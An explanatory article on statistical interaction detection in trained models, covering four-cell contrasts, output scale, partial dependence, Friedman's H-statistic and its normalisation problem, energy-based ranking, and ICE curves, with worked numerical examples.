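# Detecting which input features interact in trained models

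## What it means for features to interact

A trained model is a function that takes the values of some input features, such as a car's age and brand, and returns a prediction, such as the number of insurance claims to expect in a year. Two features interact in the model when the effect of one on the prediction depends on the value of the other. Neural networks and tree ensembles (models that combine many decision trees) learn such dependencies without being told to look for them, which is part of why they predict well and are hard to interpret. An actuary may want to know which pairs of rating factors need their own term in a tariff. For a scientist, the interaction can itself be the discovery. *Detecting Statistical Interactions with Additive Groves of Trees* (Sorokina, Caruana and colleagues, 2008) describes bird counts in which year interacted strongly with location because a fatal eye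 disease was spreading slowly out of the northeastern United States.

Four predictions are enough to show an interaction. Gao and Sun (2026), in *Beyond Interaction Scores*, give a table that contains these:

| | x₂ = 0 | x₂ = 1 | Effect of raising x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ = 1 | 100 | 120 | +20 |
| x₁ = 3 | 70 | 130 | +60 |

The contrast (130 − 70) − (120 − 100) = 40 is the interaction. Working down the columns instead of along the rows gives the same number, (130 − 120) − (70 − 100) = 40, so the interaction belongs to the pair rather than to either feature. If the last cell held 90 instead of 130, the contrast would be zero, and a sum would reproduce the table by starting from 100, subtracting 30 when x₁ is 3, and adding 20 when x₂ is 1. No function of the form g(x₁) + h(x₂) can reproduce the table with 130, because in such a function a change in x₂ has the same effect in every row. Additivity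 is a much weaker condition than linearity, since g and h can each curve or jump.

Most models have more than two inputs, so computing the contrast also requires fixing the values of the other inputs, which are called the context. Two features interact if the contrast differs from zero for some choice of their values in some context. *Predictive learning via rule ensembles* (Friedman and Popescu, 2008) starts from an equivalent definition for smooth functions, in which two features interact if the mixed second derivative with respect to them, squared and averaged over the inputs, is greater than zero. The derivative definition fails for some common models. The function max(0, x₁ + x₂), the basic unit of many neural networks, consists of two flat pieces joined at a crease, and its mixed derivative is zero everywhere except on the crease. The four-cell contrast still detects the interaction.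 When both features move between −1 and 1, the cells are 0, 0, 0 and 2, so the contrast is 2.

The contrast is a property of the function, but splitting a table into main effects (the parts that depend on one feature alone) and an interaction part is partly a matter of convention. Molnar's textbook chapter *Feature Interaction* splits a table of house prices into a base price, an amount for size, an amount for location and an extra 100,000 that only big houses in good locations receive. Applied to the table above, this method would put the whole contrast of 40 in the cell that holds 130. Another method subtracts each row's mean and each column's mean from the cells and adds back the overall mean. This leaves +10, −10, −10 and +10, which spreads the same 40 over four cells.

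Lengerich, Tan and colleagues (2019) show in *Purifying Interaction Effects with the Functional ANOVA* that, for two yes-or-no features, a model with an AND-shaped interaction term and one with an OR-shaped term can be the same function if their main effects differ to compensate. They therefore count as interaction only the variation that main effects cannot account for, and that amount depends on how often each combination of inputs occurs. The rule for dividing a function into main effects and interactions changes an interaction's measured strength but not whether it exists.

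### Three or more features

The order of an interaction is the number of features in it. Tsang, Cheng and Liu (2017), in *Detecting Statistical Interactions from Neural Network Weights*, give the definition for a set of any size: the features in the set interact unless the model is a sum of functions, one per feature in the set, each of which leaves that feature out. For three features, the absence of an interaction means that one can write

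f(x) = g₁(all features except x₁) + g₂(all except x₂) + g₃(all except x₃).

The corresponding test for three features uses eight predictions. It takes the difference between the four-cell contrast for x₁ and x₂ with x₃ at 0 and the same contrast with x₃ at 1. If the features take the values 0 and 1, the two contrasts for the product x₁x₂x₃ are 0 and 1, so the three features interact jointly. For x₁x₂ + x₂x₃ + x₁x₃, an example from Sorokina and colleagues, both contrasts are 1, so the three features do not interact jointly, although every pair does interact.

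An interaction of order three does, however, require an interaction in each of its pairs. Suppose that x₁ and x₂ did not interact. Then f would be a sum of two functions, one without x₁ and one without x₂. Adding a third function that is zero everywhere, and so does not depend on x₃, gives f the form displayed above, so f has no interaction of order three. The same argument works for the other two pairs and at every higher order.

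This subset property saves a lot of searching. Fifty features form 19,600 triples, but Sorokina and colleagues need to test only those whose three pairs were all found to interact. The property also shortens the description of a function's interactions. For x₁x₂ + sin(x₂ + x₃ + x₄), listing {1, 2} and {2, 3, 4} is enough, because the triple implies the pairs inside it.

### Interaction and correlation

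Whether features interact, as defined above, depends on what the function does with them, not on whether they are correlated in the data. The two are easy to confuse because in everyday speech, quantities that move together "interact". Gao and Sun built test problems in which each occurs without the other. In one, two inputs are noisy copies of two others, with a correlation of 0.9, but no features interact because the outcome is a sum of single-feature effects plus noise. In another, all inputs are independent, but two of them interact because the outcome contains their product.

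Correlation between input features matters a great deal for detecting interactions. When two features nearly always move together, the data contain few examples of one changing without the other, so a model can learn an interaction that is absent from the true relation.

### The scale of the output

Whether two features interact also depends on the scale used for the prediction. For example, if a model predicts a rate of exp(x₁ + x₂) and each feature is 0 or 1, the four predicted rates are 1, 2.72, 2.72 and 7.39, and the contrast is about 2.95. On the logarithmic scale, the same predictions are 0, 1, 1 and 2, and the contrast is zero.

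Classifiers raise the problem constantly, because most of them compute a logit, the logarithm of the odds p/(1 − p), and then convert it to a probability p. The following model is exactly additive in logits:

| | Logit, x₂ = 0 | Logit, x₂ = 1 | Probability, x₂ = 0 | Probability, x₂ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ = 0 | −4 | −2 | 0.018 | 0.119 |
| x₁ = 1 | 0 | 2 | 0.500 | 0.881 |

Raising x₂ adds 2 to the logit in both rows. In probabilities, it adds 0.10 in the upper row and 0.38 in the lower one, a contrast of 0.28, only because the curve that converts logits to probabilities is steep in the middle and flat near 0 and 1. *Marginal effects for the stochastic actor-oriented model* (2026), a paper on modelling actors' choices, calls a difference that arises this way "mechanical", and calls an interaction "conceptual" if it comes from a nonzero interaction coefficient in the model's formula.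 Probabilities can also be additive when logits are not. For example, probabilities of 0.1 and 0.3 in one row and 0.5 and 0.7 in the other have a contrast of 0, but their logits have a contrast of about −0.5.

A statement that two features do not interact is therefore incomplete without a scale, and *Interaction Testing in Variation Analysis* (2024) sets out separate criteria for differences in probability, log-probabilities and log-odds. In epidemiology, for example, if one risk factor doubles a 1% risk, another triples it, and together they multiply it by six, there is no interaction on the multiplicative scale. There is interaction on the additive scale, because adding the two increases would give a risk of 4%, not 6%. *Moving from two- to multi-way interactions among binary risk factors on the additive scale* (2020) proves that, under conditions this example meets, effects that multiply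 are always more than additive, and effects that add are always less than multiplicative. Two factors that both raise the risk must therefore interact on at least one of the two scales.

Some interactions remain under any increasing transformation of the prediction. In the table that opened this section, increasing x₁ from 1 to 3 lowers the prediction when x₂ is 0 and raises it when x₂ is 1. An increasing transformation preserves both directions, so none can make the table additive. When only the size of an effect varies, the interaction can depend on the scale, which has to be chosen to suit how the predictions will be used. Gao and Sun use log-rates and logits. Log-rates are the natural choice for their insurance example because the tariff is additive in the log claim rate. Molnar's chapter allows interaction scores on predicted probabilities, which may suit someone who acts on the probability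 itself. Analysts who use different scales can therefore correctly report different interactions for the same classifier.

The dispute over scale is as old as the analysis of variance. Fisher and Mackenzie (1923), in *Studies in crop variation. II. The manurial response of different potato varieties*, examined the common assumption that varieties of a crop respond differently to different manures, meaning that variety and manure interact. They suspected that many reported differences were ordinary field error. Cochran (1980), in *Fisher and the Analysis of Variance*, writes that this was Fisher's first paper on the method, that its analysis was wrong, and that Fisher rejected the additive model because he considered a multiplicative one more reasonable. Fisher (1925) then described the analysis of variance as separating the variance due to one group of causes from the variance due to others.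 The two-way form tests for an interaction by comparing the average outcomes in the cells of a table.

*Interpretable Artificial Intelligence through the Lens of Feature Interaction* (Tsang, Enouen and Liu, 2021) traces the idea from there through Tukey's 1949 test of additivity and the tree-like procedures of the 1960s to the early 2000s, when researchers began to extract interactions from accurate prediction models. An agricultural station had to grow potatoes for every cell of the table, whereas a trained model can immediately return a prediction for any cell, including combinations of inputs that don't appear in the data.

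### Partial dependence

With dozens of features there are far too many contexts to inspect one by one, and the usual remedy is to average over them. The partial dependence of a model on some chosen features is the average prediction when those features are set to given values and the others keep their values from the data. Friedman and Popescu estimate it from N data rows as

PD(v) = (1/N) × the sum, over all rows, of f(v, the other features of that row).

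Take the model from the opening table and four data rows, three with x₂ = 0 and one with x₂ = 1. To find the partial dependence on x₁, overwrite x₁ in every row, first with 1 and then with 3:

| Row | x₂ in the data | Prediction with x₁ = 1 | Prediction with x₁ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 100 | 70 |
| B | 0 | 100 | 70 |
| C | 0 | 100 | 70 |
| D | 1 | 120 | 130 |
| Average | | 105 | 85 |

Moving x₁ from 1 to 3 lowers the prediction by 20 on average, but the change is −30 in the three rows where x₂ = 0 and +10 in the one row where x₂ = 1. If the same model were given one row at x₂ = 0 and three at x₂ = 1, the average prediction would be 115 at both values of x₁, and x₁ would appear to have no effect. An interaction makes a feature's average effect depend on the mix of rows, so a flat partial dependence curve doesn't prove that the feature has no effect.

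For a pair of features, the same method sets both to every combination of values and averages over everything else, which produces a surface. If the pair does not interact, this surface is the sum of the two single-feature curves, up to a constant. Whatever remains after subtracting the curves is evidence of an interaction, and Friedman's H-statistic turns that remainder into a score. But a pair can interact and leave no remainder, because averaging can cancel the interaction. Gao and Sun give the example of a product of three features, one of which averages zero. If that feature is −1 in half the rows and 1 in the other half, the other two interact strongly in every row, but with opposite signs in the two halves, so their averaged surface is flat.

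### Whole datasets and single predictions

These averages are used for global detection, which looks for features that interact in the model's behaviour across a dataset. Local detection looks for interactions in one prediction, such as the sentiment a model assigns to one film review. In *How does this interaction affect me?*, Tsang, Rambhatla and Liu (2020) form the four cells from the actual input and a baseline. The baseline is a reference input meant to carry no signal, such as blank tokens in place of words. For "not good", the cells are the model's outputs for both words, for "not" alone, for "good" alone and for neither.

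Local and global results can legitimately differ, since a local result is always relative to the baseline. For max(0, x₁ + x₂), an input of (3, 2) and a baseline of (1, 1) give the cells 5, 3, 4 and 2. The contrast is zero because all four points lie in the region where the function is linear. With the same input, a baseline of (−3, −2) lies on the other side of the line x₁ + x₂ = 0, where the slope changes, and the contrast is 4.

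Detection also differs from attribution, which assigns features their share of a prediction. Tsang and colleagues use the example of "bad" and "awful" in a negative review. Suppose that each word alone lowers the sentiment score by 2 and that the two together lower it by 3, because the second adds little to the first. The contrast is then (−3 + 2) − (−2 − 0) = +1. The interaction is positive, but the words' joint contribution to the score is −3. A reader who took the +1 as an attribution would wrongly conclude that "bad awful" made the review more favourable. The contrast measures the departure from additivity and uses all four cells, while the attribution method in the same paper compares only the cell with both words and the cell with neither.

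### What a report of an interaction can claim

The statement "vehicle age and region interact" can mean that the fitted model contains the interaction, that a model retrained on new data would learn it again, or that the target function contains it. The target function is the true relation between the inputs and the expected outcome, which the model approximates. These claims need different evidence, and many of the field's problems come from treating evidence for one as evidence for another.

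A fitted model's predictions are enough to determine whether it contains an interaction. Gao and Sun note that such a model has some interaction between almost every pair of features, even when the data have none, because it also fits noise. It is therefore more useful to measure how strong an interaction in the model is than to check whether one exists.

An interaction that is strong in one model may not be learned by another. Gao and Sun trained two models of the same kind on separate sets of French motor insurance policies. The strongest interaction in the first model was between vehicle age and brand, and the second model reproduced 78% of its pattern. The interaction between vehicle age and region ranked fifth of 36 pairs in the first model, but the second reproduced only 3% of its pattern. Each model had learned regional corrections for new cars from relatively few policies, and the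 corrections did not match.

An interaction found in two separately trained models may still be absent from the target function. Models trained by the same algorithm share its biases, and if an input has a close copy in the data, both models may assign the copy an interaction that belongs to the original. Friedman and Popescu, who regard the target function as the real object of interest, warn that even a highly accurate model can contain substantial interactions that the target lacks. A model can also miss interactions that the target has. For example, a sum of trees with a single split each cannot represent any interaction, so a search of that model will find none.

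The number of candidate pairs makes interactions harder to detect. A model with p features has p(p − 1)/2 pairs: 45 for ten features, 435 for thirty and 1,225 for fifty. Even if none of the 1,225 pairs interacts in the target function, some pair will still rank highest when scored from a fitted model. Deciding whether its score is larger than chance would produce requires a significance test in addition to the ranking.

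## Friedman's H-statistic

Friedman and Popescu proposed the H-statistic in 2008. It gives each pair of features a single number, which can be used to rank the pairs. The statistic subtracts the two single-feature partial dependence curves from the pair's partial dependence surface and expresses what remains as a share of the surface's variation. This requires only the model's predictions, so it applies to any model. *Interpretable Machine Learning for Survival Analysis* (Langbein, Krzyziński and colleagues, 2024) adapts it to models that predict the time until an event.

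### Three identities, three statistics

Each version of the statistic comes from an equation that partial dependence must satisfy when an interaction is absent. To keep the equations short, we center the model f and every partial dependence function by subtracting their means over the data rows. PD₁ is the centered curve for x₁, PD₁₂ is the centered surface for x₁ and x₂, and PD₋₁ is the centered partial dependence on all features except x₁.

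If x₁ and x₂ do not interact, f is a sum g + h in which g leaves out x₁ and h leaves out x₂. Averaging over all the other features turns g into a function of x₂ alone and h into a function of x₁ alone. Up to constants, these are the two single-feature curves, and subtracting the means has removed the constants. Therefore

PD₁₂(x₁, x₂) = PD₁(x₁) + PD₂(x₂).

The pairwise statistic squares the gap between the two sides, adds it up over the data rows, and divides by the same sum for the surface itself:

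H₁₂² = sum of [PD₁₂ − PD₁ − PD₂]² / sum of PD₁₂².

If x₁ interacts with no other feature at all, the model splits into a function of x₁ and a function of everything else, so f = PD₁ + PD₋₁. The total statistic for x₁ measures the failure of that equation, this time against the variation of the predictions:

H₁² = sum of [f − PD₁ − PD₋₁]² / sum of f².

For three features, adding up the three pair surfaces counts every single-feature curve twice, so one copy of each has to come off again. Without a three-way interaction,

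PD₁₂₃ = PD₁₂ + PD₁₃ + PD₂₃ − PD₁ − PD₂ − PD₃,

and H₁₂₃² is the sum of the squared gaps divided by the sum of PD₁₂₃².

Friedman and Popescu meant analysts to use the statistics in a fixed order. The total statistic identifies the features that interact with any other feature. For each of these, the pairwise statistic identifies the partners. If a feature has two or more partners, the three-way statistic shows whether it interacts with them separately or jointly. The R package hstats adds a statistic for the whole model, which measures the share of the variation in the predictions that the main effects together don't explain. In the package's example, a model of house prices in Miami, that share is 10%.

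### A worked value

Let f = x₁ + x₂ + x₁x₂, where each feature is −1 or 1 and all four combinations are equally common. Averaging f over x₂ gives x₁, which is the partial dependence curve for the first feature, and averaging f over x₁ gives x₂, which is the curve for the second.

| x₁ | x₂ | Surface | Sum of the two curves | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 1 | −1 | −1 | 0 | −1 |
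| −1 | 1 | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| −1 | −1 | −1 | −2 | 1 |

The squared remainders add up to 4 and the squared surface values add up to 12, so H² is 1/3 and H is about 0.58. Some software reports H and some reports H², so values from two packages can be compared directly only if both report the same one.

Ridgeway's *interact.gbm*, the manual page for one of the R implementations, gives a formula for models of this kind. If the features are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, and the coefficients are β₁ and β₂ for the main effects and β₃ for the product, then H = β₃ / √(β₁² + β₂² + β₃²). When all three coefficients are 1, H is again 0.58.

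The value depends on the data as well as the formula. If the features took the values 0 and 1 instead, the same expression x₁ + x₂ + x₁x₂ would have a squared H of 1/19, because the single-feature curves would then include most of the product's variation.

### Interactions that cancel in the average

A nonzero gap in the first identity proves that the two features interact in the model, but they can also interact when the gap is zero, because averaging can cancel the interaction. For example, when f = x₁x₂x₃ and each feature is independently −1 or 1 with equal probability, all three pair surfaces are flat and every pairwise H is 0/0.

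The total statistic for each feature and the three-way statistic do detect the interaction. All the single-feature curves and pair surfaces are zero, so nothing is subtracted from f. The numerator of each statistic therefore equals its denominator, and the value is 1. But an analyst who follows the 2008 procedure will get stuck, because the total statistic is high for three features and the pairwise statistic then shows no interaction between any two of them. The analyst can avoid this by computing the three-way statistic whenever a feature has a high total value but no pairwise interactions.

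Real data rarely balance this exactly, and a slight imbalance can change the squared H from undefined to 1, the highest value a share can take. Suppose x₃ is 1 in 52 of 100 rows and −1 in the other 48, with the four combinations of x₁ and x₂ equally common in both groups. The surface for x₁ and x₂ is then 0.04x₁x₂, which has no main effects, so its squared H is 1.

Instead of H, Gao and Sun use a score that omits the denominator. Cancellation also affects this score because it is computed from the same averaged surface.

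### What the denominator does

The jump from no value to the maximum is a symptom of a more general problem, for which Gao and Sun give an example with four features. Let

f = 10x₁ + x₁x₂ + e·x₃x₄,

where the features are again independent and equal to −1 or 1, and e is tiny, say 0.001. The term x₁x₂ moves the prediction up or down by 1, while the term in x₃ and x₄ moves it by a thousandth.

| Pair | Surface | Main-effect energy | Interaction energy | Squared H |
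|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ and x₂ | 10x₁ + x₁x₂ | 100 | 1 | 1/101 |
| x₃ and x₄ | e·x₃x₄ | 0 | e² | 1 |

The interaction energy is the mean square of what remains of the surface after the main effects are removed, and the main-effect energy is the mean square of the part removed. In the claims table at the start of the previous section, the remainder was +10 or −10 in every cell, so the interaction energy is 100. The main-effect energy is 425, so squared H is 100/(100 + 425), or about 0.19.

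In general,

squared H = interaction energy / (main-effect energy + interaction energy).

This holds exactly if the surface is evaluated on a grid and each cell's weight is its row's weight times its column's weight. Squared H is therefore the non-additive share of a surface, regardless of the surface's size. Making e another thousand times smaller would leave the score of x₃ and x₄ at 1.

That score correctly describes the fitted model, because the joint effect of x₃ and x₄ comes entirely from their interaction. It misleads only when someone reads it as a measure of the interaction's strength. Gao and Sun treat the term e·x₃x₄ as a fitting error that shrinks as the model improves. But ranking by H puts this spurious pair first however close the model comes to the target function 10x₁ + x₁x₂, so more data do not correct the ranking.

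The formula also gives the exact condition for a reversal. Suppose that pair A has more interaction energy than pair B, and that both have some. H ranks B above A if and only if

(main-effect energy of A) / (interaction energy of A) > (main-effect energy of B) / (interaction energy of B).

In the example, the two ratios are 100 and 0. The two rankings would agree if all pairs had the same main-effect energy, but they differ because some features have much larger main effects than others. Adding a function of a single feature to a model doesn't change any pair's interaction energy, but it can bring the squared H of every pair that includes the feature close to zero. For example, if driver age gained a stronger main effect in an actuary's model, H would fall for every pair that includes driver age, even if the interactions stayed the same.

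### A guarantee for ranking by energy

Gao and Sun prove that interaction energy, unlike H, ranks pairs correctly once the model is accurate enough. Let d be the square root of the smallest interaction energy in the target function among the pairs that interact. The error of each fitted surface is its root-mean-square difference from the corresponding surface of the target function. If the largest error is below d/2, every interacting pair has more energy in the fitted model than every non-interacting pair.

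The proof uses the fact that removing the main effects from a surface is a projection, which can never make an error larger. If a pair does not interact in the target, its energy there is zero, so the square root of its energy in the fitted model is at most the error, which is less than d/2. For an interacting pair, the square root of the energy is at least d in the target and is lower in the fitted model by at most the error, so it stays above d/2.

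The theorem has two limits in practice. First, nobody knows the target function outside a simulation, so whether the errors are below d/2 can't be checked. The theorem mainly guarantees that the ranking becomes correct as the fitted surfaces converge on the true ones. Second, a pair of features counts as interacting only if its averaged surface is not additive. When the features in x₁x₂x₃ are balanced, its pairs count as non-interacting, and the theorem permits them to rank at the bottom.

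No such guarantee is possible for H, because it has no sensible value for a flat surface. As a surface flattens, squared H stays at 0 if the shape remains purely additive and at 1 if it remains purely non-additive. Pairs of irrelevant features have nearly flat surfaces whose shape is mostly noise. If 40 of 50 features are irrelevant, 780 of the 1,225 pairs consist of two irrelevant features, and a few of those surfaces will have a non-additive shape by chance.

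### The two scores on the same models

To see how much this matters, Gao and Sun computed both scores on the same fitted models. They used XGBoost, a library that builds an ensemble of trees one at a time, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones. The data came from twelve functions with known interactions, using 10,000 rows per run and 32 runs per function. They measured Recall@15, the share of truly interacting pairs that ranked in the top 15.

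Squared H reached 0.48. Its numerator alone, computed from the same predictions on the same grid, reached 0.88, about the same as a score taken directly from the structure of the trees (0.87). The hstats package reached 0.46, so the low figure for H was not specific to the authors' code.

Of the false pairs in H's top 15, 88% joined two irrelevant features. Gao and Sun also made 353,744 comparisons between a true pair and a false pair from the same run. Energy ranked the true pair higher in 99.4% of the comparisons, and H reversed the order in 7.5% of those. Most of the functions had 30 features, and therefore 435 pairs, so an average true pair has about 30 false pairs ranked above it, enough to push it out of the top 15. In the reversed comparisons, the median ratio of main-effect to interaction energy was 736 for the true pair and 103 for the false one, as the condition for a reversal requires.

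The mechanism is clear in one run, where the function's ten interacting pairs had the ten highest energies of all 435 pairs. Only five of them ranked in the top 15 by H. The other ten places went to pairs of irrelevant features whose energies were four to five orders of magnitude below that of the weakest interacting pair.

Earlier papers had reported the same failure. Greenwell, Boehmke and McCarthy (2018), in *A Simple and Effective Model-Based Variable Importance Measure*, found two pairs of irrelevant features at the top of H's ranking on a standard test function. Inglis, Parnell and Hurley (2021), in *Visualizing Variable Importance and Variable Interaction Effects in Machine Learning Models*, trained a random forest (an average of many trees, each grown on a random sample of the data) on 1,000 rows from the same function. The function's ten features include one interacting pair and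 five features unrelated to the outcome. H identified the true pair but also showed many strong interactions among the unrelated features, and these mostly disappeared when they removed the denominator.

### A different denominator, or none

Friedman and Popescu anticipated this objection. They wrote that an interaction can be highly significant without having much influence on the model's predictions, and they designed the pairwise and three-way statistics to detect such interactions too. To find only the influential ones, they suggested replacing the denominator with that of the total statistic, which is the variation of the predictions. In the four-feature example, that variation is 101 plus a negligible e². The score of x₁ and x₂ stays at about 1/101, while the score of x₃ and x₄ falls from 1 to about 10⁻⁸.

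All pairs in a model then share one denominator, so the ranking is the same as by the numerator alone. The 2008 paper already contained the fix that later authors proposed, though without the theory. The software documentation generally presents the original version as *the* H-statistic.

The paper also advises computing H only for features that matter to the model's predictions overall. Gao and Sun scored every pair, so their experiment tests H without this restriction. In the run with ten interacting pairs, every false pair that included a relevant feature ranked below the true pairs on both scores, so a perfect screen for relevance would have corrected H's ranking. But screens are seldom perfect, and ranking by energy doesn't need one.

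Removing the denominator altogether is now common. Hu, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Supervised Machine Learning Techniques*, an overview written at the bank Wells Fargo, call the result the absolute H-statistic and describe it as often used. Inglis and colleagues use the same formula throughout their paper:

unnormalised H = square root of the mean of [PD₁₂ − PD₁ − PD₂]².

For the four-feature example, it gives 1 for x₁ and x₂ and 0.001 for x₃ and x₄, the amounts by which the two products move the prediction. Molnar's chapter *Feature Interaction* gives the formula with a sum instead of the mean. The ranking within a dataset stays the same, but the values grow with the number of rows and are no longer on the scale of the predictions.

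The normalised version is still useful for comparing models that predict different things, because it has no units. It is also easy to interpret. In the Miami example, hstats' *Interaction Statistics* reports that about 8.5% of the variation in the joint effect of a house's age and its distance from the ocean comes from their interaction. This is informative for a pair already known to matter, but the unnormalised version is better for choosing pairs from a long list.

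Even without the denominator, a high value is not evidence of an interaction in the target function. In the random forest of Inglis and colleagues, a false interaction between two strongly correlated features remained, as did faint ones among other features that mattered. They attribute the faint ones to forests pulling predictions towards the middle. A forest cannot predict beyond the range of outcomes in its training data. When one feature has already brought the prediction close to the top of that range, a second feature can add little, so its effect depends on the first. The fitted model contains that interaction even if the target function is just a sum of separate feature effects.

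### Cost and sampling

H is slow to compute. With n data rows, it requires evaluating the partial dependence surface at n points, and each point requires an average over n rows. Molnar gives a worst case of 2n² predictions for a pair of features and 3n² for a total statistic, which is two and three million predictions for 1,000 rows. Inglis and colleagues used only 30 rows to compute H for all pairs in a 14-feature model, which took 16 seconds on a laptop. For a random forest with 17 features, 20 rows took 79 seconds.

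Using a random sample of the rows reduces the number of predictions (hstats uses 500 rows by default), as does evaluating each surface on a grid of values instead of at every data point. Gao and Sun use 12 values per feature, which gives 144 cells per pair, and average each cell over 3,000 rows. For 50 features, this requires about 529 million predictions, which takes a little over a minute at the speed they report, 7 million a second on one graphics card.

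Sampling makes the result vary from run to run, and the normalised statistic is especially sensitive. In the earlier example with f = x₁x₂x₃ and 100 rows, x₃ averaged 0.04 and squared H for x₁ and x₂ was 1. Another sample might differ only in that the product x₂x₃ averages 0.04 instead of zero. The estimated curve for x₁ is then 0.04x₁, but the surface is still 0.04x₁x₂, which doesn't contain that term. Subtracting the curve therefore adds variation instead of removing it, and squared H doubles to 2. The unnormalised version rises only from 0.04 to about 0.057.

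Molnar recommends repeating the computation a few times to see whether the values are stable. This checks the estimate for one fitted model but doesn't show whether a retrained model would learn the same interaction.

### Values above 1

H sometimes exceeds 1, although a share should not, and the manuals give different reasons. Ridgeway calls such values impossible and attributes them to rounding errors when main effects are weak. The h2o package, which computes H for boosted trees, returns "not a number" in such cases. The hstats documentation attributes values above 1 to extrapolation, because partial dependence combines feature values that never occur together in the data.

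Both explanations can be right, but squared H can exceed 1 even without rounding error. One example uses the model (x₁ − x₂)² and 30 data rows. Both features are −1 in eight rows, 0 in another eight, and 1 in another eight. The last six rows contain each of the other combinations of these values once. Squared H is 1.47 when evaluated at the 30 data rows, as in the original formula, but 0.8 on a grid that gives all nine combinations equal weight.

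The two features are equal in most rows, where the prediction is zero, so the surface hardly varies over the data. The single-feature curves vary considerably because they also average over unequal pairs. Their sum approximates the surface poorly where most of the data lie, so the numerator exceeds the denominator. A value well above 1 is therefore a sign that the features are correlated or that the sample of rows is too small. The value cannot exceed 1 on the grid, because the main effects and the remainder are uncorrelated there and their energies add up to that of the surface. However, the grid gives full weight to combinations that are rare in the data.

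### How large is large?

Neither version of H has a natural cutoff. Hu and colleagues note that its distribution is unknown and that no critical values exist, and they recommend looking at the partial dependence surface alongside the number. They illustrate this with an XGBoost model of default on car loans, where the highest H, 0.535, was between the number of months by which payments were already late and the number of months ahead being predicted. Predicted risk peaked one month ahead for loans three months late and two months ahead for loans two months late, and after the first few months the two curves ran almost parallel. This strong interaction largely follows from the definition of default, because the bank counts a loan as defaulted when it is 120 days overdue, which a loan three months late reaches after one more month.

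A pair's surface can also contradict its H score. Inglis and colleagues modelled the risk of cervical cancer from patients' records and kept the pairs with an unnormalised H above 0.08, a threshold they chose from a histogram of the values. One pair was a patient's number of sexual partners and her number of past sexually transmitted diseases. Its surface was flat, with no sign of an interaction.

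A threshold set by eye may be enough to choose which surfaces to plot. To test significance, Friedman and Popescu compare each H-statistic with those from models retrained on simulated data without interactions, while Gao and Sun test whether a second model reproduces the pattern.

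## Detectors based on how a feature's effect varies

Friedman's H-statistic measures what remains of a pair's joint partial dependence after subtracting the main effects. A more direct test, based on the definition of an interaction, is to measure the effect of one feature and check whether it changes with the value of another. Several detectors do this, but they define the effect differently, and that choice determines which interactions they miss.

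### The spread of partial dependence curves

In *A Simple and Effective Model-Based Variable Importance Measure*, Greenwell, Boehmke and McCarthy define the importance of a feature as the spread of its partial dependence curve, so a flat curve scores zero. The spread is the standard deviation of the curve's values, or a quarter of their range if the feature is categorical. An interaction score for x₁ and x₂ follows in four steps:

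1. Compute the pair's partial dependence surface on a grid of values.
2. Fix x₂ at one grid value, which turns the surface into a curve in x₁, and record the spread of that curve.
3. Do the same for every other grid value of x₂, and take the standard deviation of the recorded spreads.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with the two features exchanged, and average the two results.

If the surface is additive, all the curves in x₁ have the same shape and differ only in height, so their spreads are equal and the score is zero.

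In the claims table of the first section, raising x₂ from 0 to 1 adds 20 to the prediction when x₁ is 1 and 60 when x₁ is 3. These two curves have spreads of 14.1 and 42.4, and the standard deviation of those two spreads is 20. Raising x₁ from 1 to 3 changes the prediction by −30 when x₂ is 0 and by +10 when x₂ is 1. These curves have spreads of 21.2 and 7.1, with a standard deviation of 10. The pair's score is the average of 20 and 10, which is 15.

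The second direction comes out too low because a spread has no sign. The effects −30 and +10 differ by 40, but the formula uses only the difference of 20 between their sizes. For the same reason, f = x₁x₂ gets a score of exactly zero when each feature is −1 or 1, even though it is a pure interaction with a squared H of 1. Its curve in x₁ falls from 1 to −1 when x₂ is −1 and rises from −1 to 1 when x₂ is 1. Both curves have a spread of 1.41 (or 0.5 by the categorical formula), and the same holds with the features exchanged.

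Main effects can also change the score. Adding x₁ to x₁x₂ raises the score from 0 to 1, although the interaction is unchanged, because the curve in x₁ is now flat when x₂ is −1 and steep when x₂ is 1. A stronger main effect lowers H, but here it can reveal an interaction that the score would otherwise miss.

Greenwell and colleagues tested the measure on 500 rows simulated from a function by Friedman,

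y = 10 sin(πx₁x₂) + 20(x₃ − 0.5)² + 10x₄ + 5x₅ + noise,

with ten independent features between 0 and 1, five of which do not appear in the formula. In a neural network fitted to these data, x₁ and x₂ clearly had the highest score of all 45 pairs. They then fitted boosted trees. This is the model in which H ranked two irrelevant pairs first, as mentioned earlier, whereas the spread measure again put x₁ and x₂ at the top.

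The comparison is less favourable to the measure than it looks. Like the unnormalised H, the new score has no denominator, and that alone is enough to give nearly flat surfaces low scores. The test function also suits the measure, because the curves in x₁ flatten out as x₂ approaches zero. Elsewhere on the same surface, the measure does not detect a large change. As x₁ goes from 0 to 1, the sine term rises from 0 to 10 when x₂ is 0.5, but rises to 10 and falls back to 0 when x₂ is 1. The measure misses this difference because both curves have a standard deviation of 3.1.

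### One curve for each data row

The spread measure compares curves that average over all the other features. Goldstein, Kapelner and colleagues (2013), in *Peeking Inside the Black Box*, instead draw a separate curve for each data row. This individual conditional expectation (ICE) curve shows the model's prediction as one feature varies and the rest of the row stays fixed. The partial dependence curve is the average of the ICE curves over all rows.

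If x₁ interacts with no other feature, the model can be written as g(x₁) + h(the other features). The curves for any two rows then differ by a constant, the difference between their values of h, so all the curves are parallel. If any two curves are not parallel, x₁ must interact with at least one other feature in the model. This works for interactions of any order. For f = x₁x₂x₃, where the pair surfaces can all be flat, the curves for x₁ slope upwards in rows where x₂x₃ is 1 and downwards in rows where it is −1.

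Goldstein and colleagues simulated 1,000 rows in which the slope of x₂ was +5 when x₃ was at least 0 and −5 otherwise, then fitted boosted trees. The partial dependence curve for x₂ was nearly flat, which suggested that the feature had no effect, but the ICE curves formed an X.

In real models the curves start at very different heights, which makes it hard to see whether they are parallel. Centring solves this by subtracting from each curve its value at a chosen point, usually the lowest value of the feature. All the curves then start from zero, and they spread apart only if there is an interaction. In a random forest that predicted house prices in Boston, the average curve for the age of the homes was almost flat, but the centred curves spread apart by up to 14% of the range of prices.

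Taking the derivative of each curve shows where the interaction occurs. Without an interaction, the derivative curves coincide, so their standard deviation at each value of the feature shows where they diverge. In the Boston model this happened mostly above an age of about 60. (The feature is the average age of homes in a census tract.)

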